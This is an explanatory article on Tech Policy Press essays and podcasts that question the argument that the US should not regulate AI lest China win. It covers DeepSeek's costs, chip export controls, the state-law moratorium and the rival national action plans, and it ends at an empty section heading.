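# Tech Policy Press critiques of the US-China AI race narrative

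## The publication and the argument it questions

Tech Policy Press is a nonprofit online publication about technology and democracy. Since the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the publication's contributors have published a run of essays and podcast interviews about the race argument. This argument, common in Washington, is that the United States should not regulate artificial intelligence because regulation would let China pull ahead. It usually appears with an arms-race framing, which describes AI development as a contest between states that one side wins and the other loses. But someone can believe that the United States and China are in an arms race and still want American AI companies regulated.

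### Tech Policy Press

Justin Hendrix co-founded Tech Policy Press in 2020, according to his speaker biography at Digital Content Next. He is its chief executive and editor, and hosts its podcast. His Tech Policy Press biography lists more than a decade at The Economist, mostly on the business side, and a period running NYC Media Lab. Hendrix and his co-founder Bryan Jones, who now chairs the board, provided most of the initial funding. Since then, the MacArthur, Ford and Knight foundations, the Omidyar Network and Reset.tech have given grants, and the search company DuckDuckGo has made donations. Tech Policy Press describes its aim as advancing "a pro-democracy movement in tech" and puts concentration of power first among its concerns, so it is unlikely to be neutral about the size of American technology companies.

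Tech Policy Press published more than 1,100 posts in 2025 (Hendrix and Lennett, 2025, *Top 30 Most Read Pieces on Tech Policy Press in 2025*) and 86 podcast episodes (Hendrix, 2025, *Top 15 Most Listened Tech Policy Press Podcasts in 2025*). Staff and fellows report news, such as the House vote in May 2025 for a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Outside contributors write most of the argument, and the guidelines for them distinguish two kinds of article. An "analysis" uses evidence to explain a policy debate, a bill or a piece of research. A "perspective" takes a clear position on what should or should not happen. Both typically run to between 800 and 1,500 words and use links instead of footnotes. Contributors are unpaid and must disclose any affiliation or funding that bears on their subject.

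A perspective on China is therefore a short signed opinion, and most of its evidence is in the sources it links to. The publication states that contributors' opinions do not necessarily reflect its views or its board's. Podcast guests speak for the publication even less, because Hendrix often brings together people with different commitments. In *AI Governance Reaches Crisis Point Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit* (Hendrix, 2026), he moderated a panel that included a retired Air Force officer, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations and Amba Kak, who co-directs the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the largest technology companies.

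The disclaimer has a limit, though, because editors receive far more submissions than they can run and choose which to publish. Their choices can show which way the publication leans. They cannot show that it holds a view on, say, chip exports, and its contributors certainly do not share one.

### The race argument and its four premises

Politicians from both American parties make short versions of the argument. When a reporter asked President Trump in September 2026 whether the AI industry should slow down or face regulation, he answered that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins". Superville and Tang (2026) reported the exchange for the Associated Press in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, noting that he also accepted the need for some regulation without saying what kind. The law professors Arbel and Tokson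 (2026) collected other examples for the legal site Lawfare in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, wanted to beat China by out-innovating it, not by burdening developers with European-style rules. Chuck Schumer, who leads the Senate's Democrats, warned that a country behind on AI would fall behind everywhere.

The case is stronger than slogans like these suggest. A careful defender would begin with the breadth of the technology. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), a defence scholar and a physicist who has founded semiconductor companies, open *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* by saying that AI could greatly amplify a state's power, and that this is why the United States and China are investing heavily in it. If so, a lead in AI is also a lead in weapons, science and industry. If AI systems also increasingly help to build their successors, a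 lead of a few months might grow, and a law that delayed American companies by those months would do damage that no later law could undo. And if Chinese developers carried on regardless, American restraint would only change who first had a dangerous technology, without keeping it out of the world.

Put that way, the argument rests on four premises:

1. The United States and China are after the same prize.
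2. Being ahead brings a large and lasting advantage.
3. Regulation would slow American developers enough to lose the lead.
4. China would not restrain itself.

Premise 1 is less simple than it looks, because American officials have not agreed on what the prize is. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a history published by Transformer, which covers AI policy, describes a change between administrations. Under President Biden, several influential officials feared that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can match people across most intellectual work, would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so great that no rival could undo it. Some of Trump's advisers doubted that AGI was near. For David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, winning meant that most of the world would run on American chips and software. A race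 to build AGI has something like a finish line, whereas countries gain and lose market share all the time.

The choice of prize largely determines how much the argument depends on premise 2. Arbel and Tokson deny that a lead would last. They argue that knowledge about AI leaks through published papers, researchers who change jobs, and distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. Competitors can also learn from a leader's success which approaches are worth trying. OpenAI showed in September 2024 that a model trained to reason at length before answering could work, and DeepSeek had a comparable one four months later. Arbel and Tokson concede that some technological leads have lasted for decades, in stealth aircraft and in the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. But those leads rest on factories and on craft knowledge that is hard to copy, and they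 think AI models are different.

Arbel and Tokson's answer to the possibility of self-improving AI is weaker. They point out that returns to scale in AI are log-linear, meaning each further step in performance takes a multiple of the previous resources, and they expect electricity and hardware to become the bottleneck. But scaling laws of that kind describe how performance improves with more computing power when the method stays the same, and an AI system that improved AI research would change the method. Arbel and Tokson allow that exponential returns from self-improvement would change their analysis, and much of the disagreement about premise 2 is about how likely those returns are. Under steady exponential growth, a rival that began the same process six months late would stay six months behind, while the absolute difference in capability widened.

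Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on 11 December 2025, is the plainest official statement of premise 3. Published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it states that to win the race, American AI companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". It directs the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order's reasoning is narrower than that phrase suggests. Its main practical objection is that fifty states could produce fifty different sets of rules, which start-ups in particular would struggle to follow, and its remedy is a single "minimally burdensome" national standard. It also tells the officials drafting that standard not to propose overriding state laws on child safety. This objection supports having one set of rules rather than none, but politicians who invoke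 China often move from arguing for one to arguing for none. The order also doesn't estimate how long any state law delays a developer or how large the American lead is, and premise 3 depends on comparing the two.

Vice President JD Vance gave the best-known illustration of premise 4 when he said that if the United States paused to work on safety, Americans might find themselves "enslaved" to AI under Chinese control. This fear makes sense only if China would not pause as well. Arbel and Tokson reply with the security dilemma, a standard idea in international relations in which one state's defensive preparations look like a threat to another, which responds in kind, leaving both less safe. On this view, talk of a race helps to produce the Chinese behaviour it predicts. That is a good reason to be careful with such talk, though it does not refute premise 4, since a self-fulfilling prediction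 still comes true. But if China's refusal to slow down is partly a response to American conduct, then a change in that conduct, or an agreement between the two governments, might alter it.

Even if one accepts all four premises, the conclusion that the United States should not regulate follows only if losing the lead would be worse than the harm the regulation would have prevented. Most speakers leave that comparison unstated. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, made it openly when he argued that the risks of moving too slowly on military AI outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning how closely a system's behaviour matches what people intend. Arbel and Tokson think an American lead is worth having, but that the comparison still has to be made law by law, as it is for prescription drugs or toxic chemicals. The result depends heavily on how dangerous one thinks AI is. A person who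 expects advanced AI to threaten human survival and a person who mainly worries about biased hiring software could accept the same four premises and judge the comparison quite differently.

### From antitrust to AI

American companies were using a version of this argument well before chatbots existed. Transformer dates the fear of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, appeared before the Senate after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica improperly obtained users' data. During a break he left his notes open on the table, and an Associated Press photographer took a picture of them, Time reported. The notes included a reply in case a senator asked whether Facebook should be broken up. Bloomberg Law's *How Zuckerberg Planned to Rebut Questions About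 Facebook Breakup* (2018) quotes the reply, which described American technology companies as a "key asset for America" and added that a "break up strengthens Chinese companies".

That line was prepared, but Zuckerberg made a similar argument aloud about facial recognition, telling senators that restrictions on American innovation would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. His arguments concerned the size of a social network and the consent of its users, but the same reasoning later served, with very little change, as an argument against rules for AI models.

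The AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023) is the fullest early account of this use of China, and it traces the argument through three areas of policy. In antitrust, it quotes Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's second-in-command, saying in 2019 that China's large technology companies would not be broken up. Two years later the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook, published a paper calling a set of competition bills a threat to national security. The paper objected, among other things, that limits on mergers would bind American companies but not their foreign rivals. Twelve former security officials then signed a similar letter, and Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to large technology companies.

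In 2022 an executive at the US Chamber of Commerce used the same argument against a proposed federal privacy act, saying it could make American companies less competitive in a global AI race with China. In the third area, industrial policy, the argument was instead a reason for the government to do more. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired, called for much higher federal spending on AI. It also warned that a few companies' dominance of the industry threatened American competitiveness. According to the AI Now Institute, that warning faded from later proposals. A planned public computing resource for researchers, for instance, would in practice have had to rent its capacity from the same few companies.

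AI Now was not neutral in these fights. It favours stronger antitrust and privacy law, and in its report it calls the industry's use of the argument cynical. The quotations and the lobbying record still show whose interests the argument served, but they do not show that it was wrong, since a company can profit from saying something true.

The report tests only premise 4. While American lobbyists were saying that China left its companies alone, Beijing was fining Alibaba and Tencent under its competition law and developing data-protection rules. Sandberg's prediction still holds, because a fine is not a break-up. AI Now notes that some scholars read the crackdown as the Chinese state reasserting control over private companies, which is a different motive from protecting the public. Still, a government willing to burden its most successful technology companies will not accept just any risk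 to keep them ahead. Antitrust fines are thin evidence, though, about whether it would accept limits on the most advanced AI.

### Export controls

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. These export controls matter because developers need very large numbers of such chips to train an AI model and to run it for users. The chip historian Chris Miller considers this computing power, known as compute, the main driver of AI's growth, according to Carnegie Mellon University's report of a talk he gave there. A government can try to stop shipments of chips, unlike published research, which crosses borders freely.

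The chip controls are part of the same rivalry as the race argument, but they hold Chinese developers back instead of freeing American ones. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* calls for removing "onerous regulation" and enforcing chip controls more strictly as parts of one effort to win. Many people who want to win disagree about the controls. Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, has called for tighter ones because he fears what would follow if China built powerful AI first. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips in question, calls the controls misguided. Sacks has argued that having Chinese AI run on American chips is better than giving China a reason to make its own.

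## January 2025: DeepSeek and the dispute over chip export controls

On 20 January 2025, the day of President Trump's second inauguration, DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason step by step before answering. The company had built it on V3, a general-purpose model released the month before. Both are open-weight models, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's own paper, reports that R1 came close to o1, then OpenAI's leading reasoning model. R1 scored 79.8% on a 2024 American mathematics competition against o1's 79.2%, though it did much worse on a test of factual recall (30.1% against 47.0%).

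A week later the DeepSeek app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, and investors were selling technology shares. Nvidia lost more than $600 billion of its market value on 27 January, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a 2025 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The Nasdaq fell by more than 3%. Investors reasoned that if a Chinese company could match American models with a small fraction of the chips, everyone would soon need fewer chips.

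### What $5.6 million paid for

Much of the alarm came from DeepSeek's estimate, in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), that training V3 cost $5.576 million. DeepSeek calculated this by multiplying 2.788 million GPU-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, which is one AI chip running for one hour. The total is equivalent to about eight weeks of work for the 2,048 chips DeepSeek used. These were H800s, which Nvidia had made for the Chinese market.

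So the figure is an estimate of what it would cost to rent the chips for one training run. DeepSeek stated in the same report that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries and the cost of running the model for users. R1 added only $294,000 at the same rental price, based on the 147,000 GPU-hours listed in a later version of its paper, which again leaves out preparatory experiments that DeepSeek ran on older chips. The company's resources were much larger. CSIS reports that by mid-2022 its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips and had spent roughly $180 million on two data centres. The consultancy SemiAnalysis, relying on anonymous industry sources, later put the two companies' spending on servers at $1.63 billion.

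The day after the market fall, Tech Policy Press published *DeepSeek Prompts a Rethink* (2025), in which Hendrix interviewed Karen Hao, a journalist who had covered China and technology for the Wall Street Journal. Hao said that DeepSeek had trained its model for only $6 million, compared with $10 billion or more for the state of the art at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. The $6 million figure is about right for the V3 and R1 training runs together, but $10 billion is closer to what a whole company might raise or spend, so comparing them makes DeepSeek look well over a thousand times cheaper.

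Comparisons between individual training runs give a ratio closer to ten. Meta used 30.84 million GPU-hours, on better chips, to train Llama 3.1 405B, which performed no better than V3, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). That is eleven times as many hours as V3 took. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, gives estimates of $50 million to $100 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4. Anthropic later said that training Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost "tens of millions" of dollars, as an analyst notes in Creative Strategies' *Dispelling DeepSeek Myths, Studying V3*. A tenfold saving is large, but it does not suggest that American companies had wasted almost all their money.

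### Karen Hao's argument

Hao was not surprised that someone had trained a good model cheaply. She thought AI researchers had largely stopped looking for ways to do it. Before ChatGPT, they had tried many kinds of neural network and many ways to make them efficient. Then nearly everyone settled on feeding more data to transformers, the design behind current language models, in ever-larger data centres. She called this a "dogma" that companies had adopted for its short-term commercial promise, not because of any scientific truth.

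Hao argued that American companies waited for the next Nvidia chip and bought it in bulk, but export controls kept Chinese companies from buying enough chips to do the same. In 2023 she had reported on Chinese researchers who were combining different generations of Nvidia chips with Chinese ones and working out how to train a model across several sites. She thought the controls had given Chinese engineers a two-year head start in making do with less. She also attributed DeepSeek's success to more Chinese researchers staying in China, partly because of the pandemic and American immigration policy, and to the company's flat organisation of about 150 people, which encouraged junior staff to pursue their own ideas.

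Hao argued that abundant money had the opposite effect in the United States. The week before, OpenAI and the Japanese investor SoftBank had announced at the White House a $500 billion plan for data centres called Stargate. Hao remembered colleagues at a Silicon Valley start-up calling a SoftBank investment the "kiss of death", because a company with that much capital no longer had to fix its technology or its business.

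Hendrix then asked what she would put to the industry if she were a policymaker. Hao said she would ask how much companies were investing in efficiency, but she quickly turned to regulation, which she called "actually sometimes an accelerator" because it can help businesses last. She wanted:

- a data privacy law, and more transparency about the data that companies use to train models;
- limits on the size of data centres, and rules on their sources of energy;
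- an end to building data centres through shell companies, so that residents would know who was coming and could refuse;
- rules on water use, since some of OpenAI's largest data centres were in the Arizona desert and drew on the shrinking Colorado River.

Hao said politicians had avoided such rules because they feared over-regulating, and Silicon Valley's standard objection had been "what about China". She thought this objection had backfired and was "just a rhetorical tool and not something grounded in reality".

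Hendrix had offered a more cautious version earlier in the conversation. He wondered whether DeepSeek cast doubt on the industry's case for staving off regulation, and whether preserving competition might have kept American companies leaner. The point about competition is an argument for antitrust more than for rules about AI models, and it directly counters Zuckerberg's 2018 note about a Facebook break-up.

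Hao's technical argument is half right. Efficiency was improving fast, as she said, but DeepSeek did not refute scaling. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses only 37 billion for each token. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies formulas based on existing scaling laws to V3's published dimensions and predicts about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. DeepSeek's design was unusually efficient but followed the same laws, so a company with more chips could use it to train a better model.

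American companies acted as if they agreed. Soon afterwards, according to CSIS, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon announced plans to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI chips and data centres in 2025, nearly 50% more than the year before. Nvidia's share price mostly recovered.

### From scarce chips to domestic rules

Hao's argument is weakest where she moves from export controls to regulation. The controls kept chips from foreign companies, whereas a privacy law would impose quite different constraints on American ones, so how DeepSeek coped with the controls is poor evidence of what such a law would do.

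Even where the two constraints are alike, as with a limit on data centre size, DeepSeek's example concerns efficiency, not total output. A company that gets twice as much from each chip but has a quarter of the chips produces half as much. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) concedes that necessity pushed DeepSeek's engineers towards clever tricks, but notes that nobody would advise Meta or OpenAI to give up 90% of their computing resources. Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim similarly argue in RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) that if less compute led to better innovation, start-ups with few chips would lead the field.

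But most of Hao's rules would not take chips away from anyone. Requiring a company to put its own name on a planning application would delay it somewhat and might cause it to lose some disputes with residents. The case for that rule rests on how it helps residents, regardless of DeepSeek. The race argument has more force against limits on data-centre size or a local right of refusal, because those could reduce the compute available to American developers.

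DeepSeek does support the narrower conclusion that leaving American companies alone had not been enough to keep them far ahead. In January 2025 the United States had no general law on AI and no federal privacy law of the kind Hao wanted, yet a Chinese company had come close to the best American models. This is a reason to doubt claims that deregulation is the way to win, but it does not show that regulation would have done no harm.

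A strong Chinese model can just as easily be taken as proof that the race is real. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957, and Hendrix himself raised the possibility that the country would double down. If the American lead is a few months rather than a few years, a law that delays developers by three months uses up much more of it. This makes premise 3 of the race argument, that regulation would make the United States lose its lead, easier to believe. But R1 also counts against premise 2, that a lead lasts, because a company of about 150 people had closed most of the gap with chips its rivals considered second-rate.

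Views on chip export controls did not reliably predict views on domestic regulation. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published the day after the podcast, agrees with Hao about the controls but draws the opposite lesson about regulation. Under the slogan "Scarcity fosters innovation", it argues that the controls may be speeding China up, and it recommends domestic investment and an "innovation-friendly" regulatory climate. Brookings discloses that Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft are among its donors and says they did not influence the piece. The Foundation for American Innovation wanted stricter controls, but it also thought that licensing schemes for models as capable as those of 2024 would fail because the models would spread regardless.

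### Did the controls fail?

Whether DeepSeek showed that export controls had failed depends on which controls one means. The first rules, in October 2022, restricted a chip only if it exceeded limits on both processing power and interconnect speed, the rate at which chips pass data to one another. American officials expected that Nvidia would need years to design a new chip that complied. CSIS reports that they did not know Nvidia could slow the interconnect of a finished A100 by blowing fuses on it, without reducing its processing power. Nvidia sold the modified chip in China as the A800, then followed it with the H800, a lightly re-engineered version of its best chip, the H100.

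Both chips were legal to sell in China until the Biden administration tightened the rules in October 2023. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on H800s, so its success came largely from chips that the controls had been meant to stop. RAND's researchers point out that if the controls had worked, DeepSeek would have had to use the H20, a later chip for the Chinese market with less than a sixth of the H100's computing performance.

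DeepSeek may also have had chips it could not admit to having. According to CSIS, large networks were smuggling H100s by early 2024, and some Chinese media reported that DeepSeek had trained R1 on these chips. But many of DeepSeek's engineering tricks make sense only for chips with a slow interconnect, which suggests the company's account of V3 is true.

DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, did not think scarcity had helped. In a July 2024 interview, he said money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Elsewhere he said Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing power to get the same results. Liang had an obvious interest in seeing the bans lifted, but he said this six months before R1 made the controls widely debated. After R1's release, DeepSeek had outages and temporarily stopped accepting new users.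 The company blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS thinks a chip shortage is the more likely cause.

The controls may also have contributed little to DeepSeek's efficiency. Lin and Heim estimate that better algorithms have halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, and that hardware performance for the same money has doubled every two years. Together, those rates imply that costs fell by a factor of about eleven in the 21 months between the releases of GPT-4 and V3. By this rough calculation, a model of the same quality as GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50–100 million, should have cost roughly $4–9 million by December 2024. DeepSeek's figure falls within that range. V3 was better than GPT-4, so the company was somewhat ahead of the trend, but the trend had begun long before the controls.

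Critics of the controls tend to miss CSIS's point that Nvidia could not make enough chips to meet demand, so each chip it did not sell in China went to another customer, most likely an American one.

However, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* treats DeepSeek's V3 as proof that export controls cannot completely prevent China from building good models. CSIS, which supports the controls, says they can at best slow Chinese efforts.

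### Loosening and tightening, 2025–2026

Both governments soon began to bargain with export controls. China restricted exports of rare earths, metals that many high-technology products need, then agreed in June 2025 to license them again. In return, the United States lifted its newest controls and allowed licensed sales of the H20, a deal described in CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*. Lin and Heim had wanted to ban the H20 because it is well suited to running trained models despite its weak processing power. The Trump administration later allowed sales of the more powerful H200 too. In *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (2026), Sam Bresnick argued that Washington, alarmed by the rare earth restrictions, might be giving up a long-term technological advantage for short-term stability.

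In *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*, published by Tech Policy Press, Esposito and Sergi (2026) wrote that a bipartisan consensus for restricting chips had broken down into a three-way standoff between Congress, the White House and the chip industry. Two months later, Daniel Castro argued on the same site, in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* (2026), that the controls had caused China some friction but had also hastened its drive for self-sufficiency and strengthened competing AI industries. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, has a summary of the essay on its website. Castro wants policy to focus on innovation, investment and American technological influence abroad, which is close to what Brookings had recommended.

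In November 2026 the administration reversed direction. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on the 12th, amid a scandal involving a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers. Within days the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access. Until then, Chinese companies that could not legally buy advanced Nvidia chips could still rent time on them in data centres abroad. The Foundation for American Innovation had asked Congress to close this gap in January 2025, and Brookings had listed it among the controls' weaknesses. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026).

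The rule is too new to have produced results. Even if it slows Chinese developers for now, tighter controls might give China a stronger chip industry later. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a note that Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds published on 2 December 2026, estimates how many times more compute the United States would have than Chinese companies could use. In the looser scenario, Washington lets Chinese companies rent American compute through large American cloud providers. In the stricter one it enforces the remote-access rule, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences, which doubles the American advantage in 2027 from six times to twelve. By 2030 the outcome depends heavily on Chinese factories:

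| US compute advantage in 2030 | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 5 times | 3 times |
| Stricter controls | 17 times | 5 times |

If American policy has no effect on Chinese production, stricter controls leave the United States further ahead in both the slow and fast cases. Castro argues that policy does have an effect, and that stricter controls would move China from the slow case to the fast one. But by Rhodium's numbers, the United States would then have a fivefold advantage in 2030 under either policy, and stricter controls would have given it a larger advantage in the years before. Stricter controls would leave the United States worse off in 2030 only if they pushed Chinese production beyond the fast case.

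Some evidence suggests that China's efforts do not depend much on what Washington allows to be sold. In *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, which supports the controls, notes that the Communist Party's policy of technological self-reliance predates them. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, found that H200 sales were easing Chinese companies' immediate shortage of compute without appearing to slow the push for Chinese chips. But a ban on Nvidia's chips guarantees customers for Chinese chipmakers, which can still speed up a long-standing policy.

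A fivefold or even twelvefold advantage in compute might also give a lead of only months in AI, since V3 at least equalled Llama 3.1 405B with an eleventh of the GPU-hours. In another CSIS report, *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, Wessner (2026) concludes that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership, and recommends narrower restrictions and sustained investment at home.

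The value of a delay of some months depends partly on how the United States would use it. Goujon and Reynolds describe a position, which they associate with Anthropic and many China hawks, that favors using chip controls to hold China back so that American companies can be more careful. On this view, if AI systems that build their own successors are dangerous enough to justify speed limits on American developers, the United States can accept those limits only if China slows down too. Hao, by contrast, thought the United States could regulate its companies without worrying about China at all.

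## Mid-2025: state AI laws, two national plans and who gains from race talk

Four months after Hao's interview, the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. The country still had no general federal law on AI, so most of its AI regulation was state law.

### The ten-year moratorium

The House approved the moratorium on 22 May 2025 as part of a large budget package. The moratorium covered any state or local law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, except general laws that treat AI like any other technology. It included no federal rules to replace the state and local ones.

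Supporters of the moratorium complained mainly of a patchwork of conflicting laws, as Trump later did in his executive order, but they also used the race argument. In the law article *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) records their warning that without the moratorium the United States would lose the AI arms race to China. The chief executive of the American Edge Project, a Meta-funded advocacy group, said a patchwork of state laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead", according to Transformer. Richards (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, argued more mildly that the pause would give Congress time to write a national framework and keep the country a global leader in AI.

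Forty state attorneys general from both parties opposed the moratorium. The Senate's version was a "temporary pause" that states would have to accept to get money from a federal infrastructure fund, according to the privacy association IAPP's *How proposed AI enforcement moratorium cuts into US state-level powers*. On 1 July senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The margin may overstate how many senators disliked the idea, since legislators often abandon a provision once it is clearly going to fail.

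### What Tech Policy Press contributors said

Gideon Lichfield (2025), a former editor-in-chief of WIRED, accepted in *Why Both Sides Are Right—and Wrong—About A Moratorium on State AI Laws* that conflicting rules for AI developers would burden the industry, especially small companies. He cited New York's RAISE Act, then still a bill, which required safety protocols and audits. But he found that most state laws limit how people use AI. New Hampshire and Alabama, for instance, had banned AI-generated deepfakes in political campaigns, and Illinois had barred employers from letting hiring software infer an applicant's race from a zip code. Lichfield compared such laws to speed limits, which do not dictate what cars Ford builds. He favoured pausing only the rules for developers and letting states legislate freely on uses, so that they could learn from fifty experiments at once.

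*Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws* (Hendrix, 2025) contains eight contributions, two of them in favour of the moratorium. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that more than 1,000 pending measures threatened interstate commerce. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute said the moratorium's test was simple because it depended only on whether a law singled out AI. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union found the text much less clear. The exception for general laws listed three conditions joined by "and". One was that the law be meant to remove barriers to AI or speed up tasks such as licensing. Civil rights and privacy laws rarely have that purpose, so on a plain reading the exception might not have covered them.

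Rotenberg, Hickok and Randolph (2025), in *Proposed Moratorium on US State AI Laws is Short-Sighted and Ill-Conceived*, wanted Congress to set a national minimum that states could exceed. They also said the moratorium would benefit the large technology companies that had lobbied for it.

Neither Lichfield nor any of the eight contributions mentions China directly. Rotenberg and his co-authors only allude to it, by citing the Texas attorney general's investigation of DeepSeek as an example of state enforcement. They could have added that the moratorium, which its supporters defended as a way to beat China, might have hindered an investigation of a Chinese company.

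So these pieces do not answer the race argument, but Lichfield's distinction between development and use helps with premise 3. A ban on deepfakes in campaign advertising does not delay the training of a new model. Most state laws are therefore irrelevant if the race is to build the most capable model. They matter more if the race is for widespread adoption, because a rule about hiring software could make employers slower to buy it.

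### Federal attempts after the Senate vote

By November 2025, Republican lawmakers were already trying again to stop states from enforcing AI laws, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. In December, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a task force to sue states and told the Commerce Department to deny some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws (Federal Register). Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, replied in Tech Policy Press that a president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

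The administration's pressure may have had some effect anyway. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI Act with a law based mainly on giving people notice. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had sued over the original, but no court had ruled yet. Butler's group said the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements. But a month later, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning.

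By the end of November 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI rules. The leading bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that an earlier draft would have overridden state laws for three years. The FRONTIER Act applies only to developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the largest of them would have to publish a safety framework, undergo an annual audit and let a licensed outside verifier see their records. The Commerce Department could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. In exchange, states could not impose new duties on developers for catastrophic risk transparency, auditing or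 incident reporting, though they could still regulate how people use AI.

That is close to Lichfield's division, except that he proposed a pause on rules for developers and the bill gives them federal rules. In November Trahan published a revised outline that would preserve any state law more protective than the federal one, much as Rotenberg and his co-authors had wanted. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). That improves the revised version's chances, though Trump could veto it.

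### Two action plans

On 23 July 2025, three weeks after the Senate vote, the White House published its AI Action Plan. Three days later, China released a Global AI Governance Action Plan at a conference in Shanghai. In *Unpacking China's Global AI Governance Plan*, Hendrix (2025) interviewed Graham Webster, a Stanford researcher who had just returned from the conference. Webster edits DigiChina, a project that translates and explains Chinese technology policy.

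Webster thought the timing was probably a coincidence but found the contrast stark. The American plan has "Winning the race" on its cover and refers to global dominance, keeping adversaries' technology out of the country and forming an alliance of like-minded states. The Chinese plan proposes to work through the United Nations, build AI infrastructure around the world and share data across borders. It also gives companies and other non-government groups a role in governing AI, whereas China has traditionally wanted governments alone to govern the internet. But both plans encourage open models and the use of AI to modernise industry, and Webster thought neither government had worked out when a model becomes too dangerous to release openly.

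He was skeptical of the Chinese plan, calling its language "pretty fluffy" and saying it committed Beijing to nothing specific. No other government had signed it. He also pointed out that China can veto decisions in the UN Security Council, which makes the United Nations a convenient forum for it.

Webster's account complicates premise 1, that the two countries are after the same prize. People in Chinese AI companies knew that American chip policy aimed to hold them back, and they felt the competition. But he heard more in Shanghai about manufacturing and power systems than about superintelligence. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI, and that Beijing has made no concerted effort to pool the country's compute, as a state project to build AGI would require. Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, do want to build it.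 On this evidence, the Chinese government was at most half-heartedly racing to build AGI in 2025. The two countries competed much more directly for industrial strength and foreign customers.

That April, Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, had told a House committee that within five to ten years every American would have the equivalent of an Einstein in their pocket, and asked, "What if that Einstein is a Chinese one?" Hendrix put the question to Webster, who replied that it would not matter for doing maths or writing code. Webster acknowledged that Chinese chatbots avoid politically sensitive history, and he took military uses of AI seriously. If a sudden leap in AI were coming, he said, the Pentagon would reasonably want it to happen in the United States. He was agnostic about whether one was coming, and thought it an "insane assumption" that its developers would stay in control of it. He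 wanted American officials to specify what they were competing over.

### China's own rules

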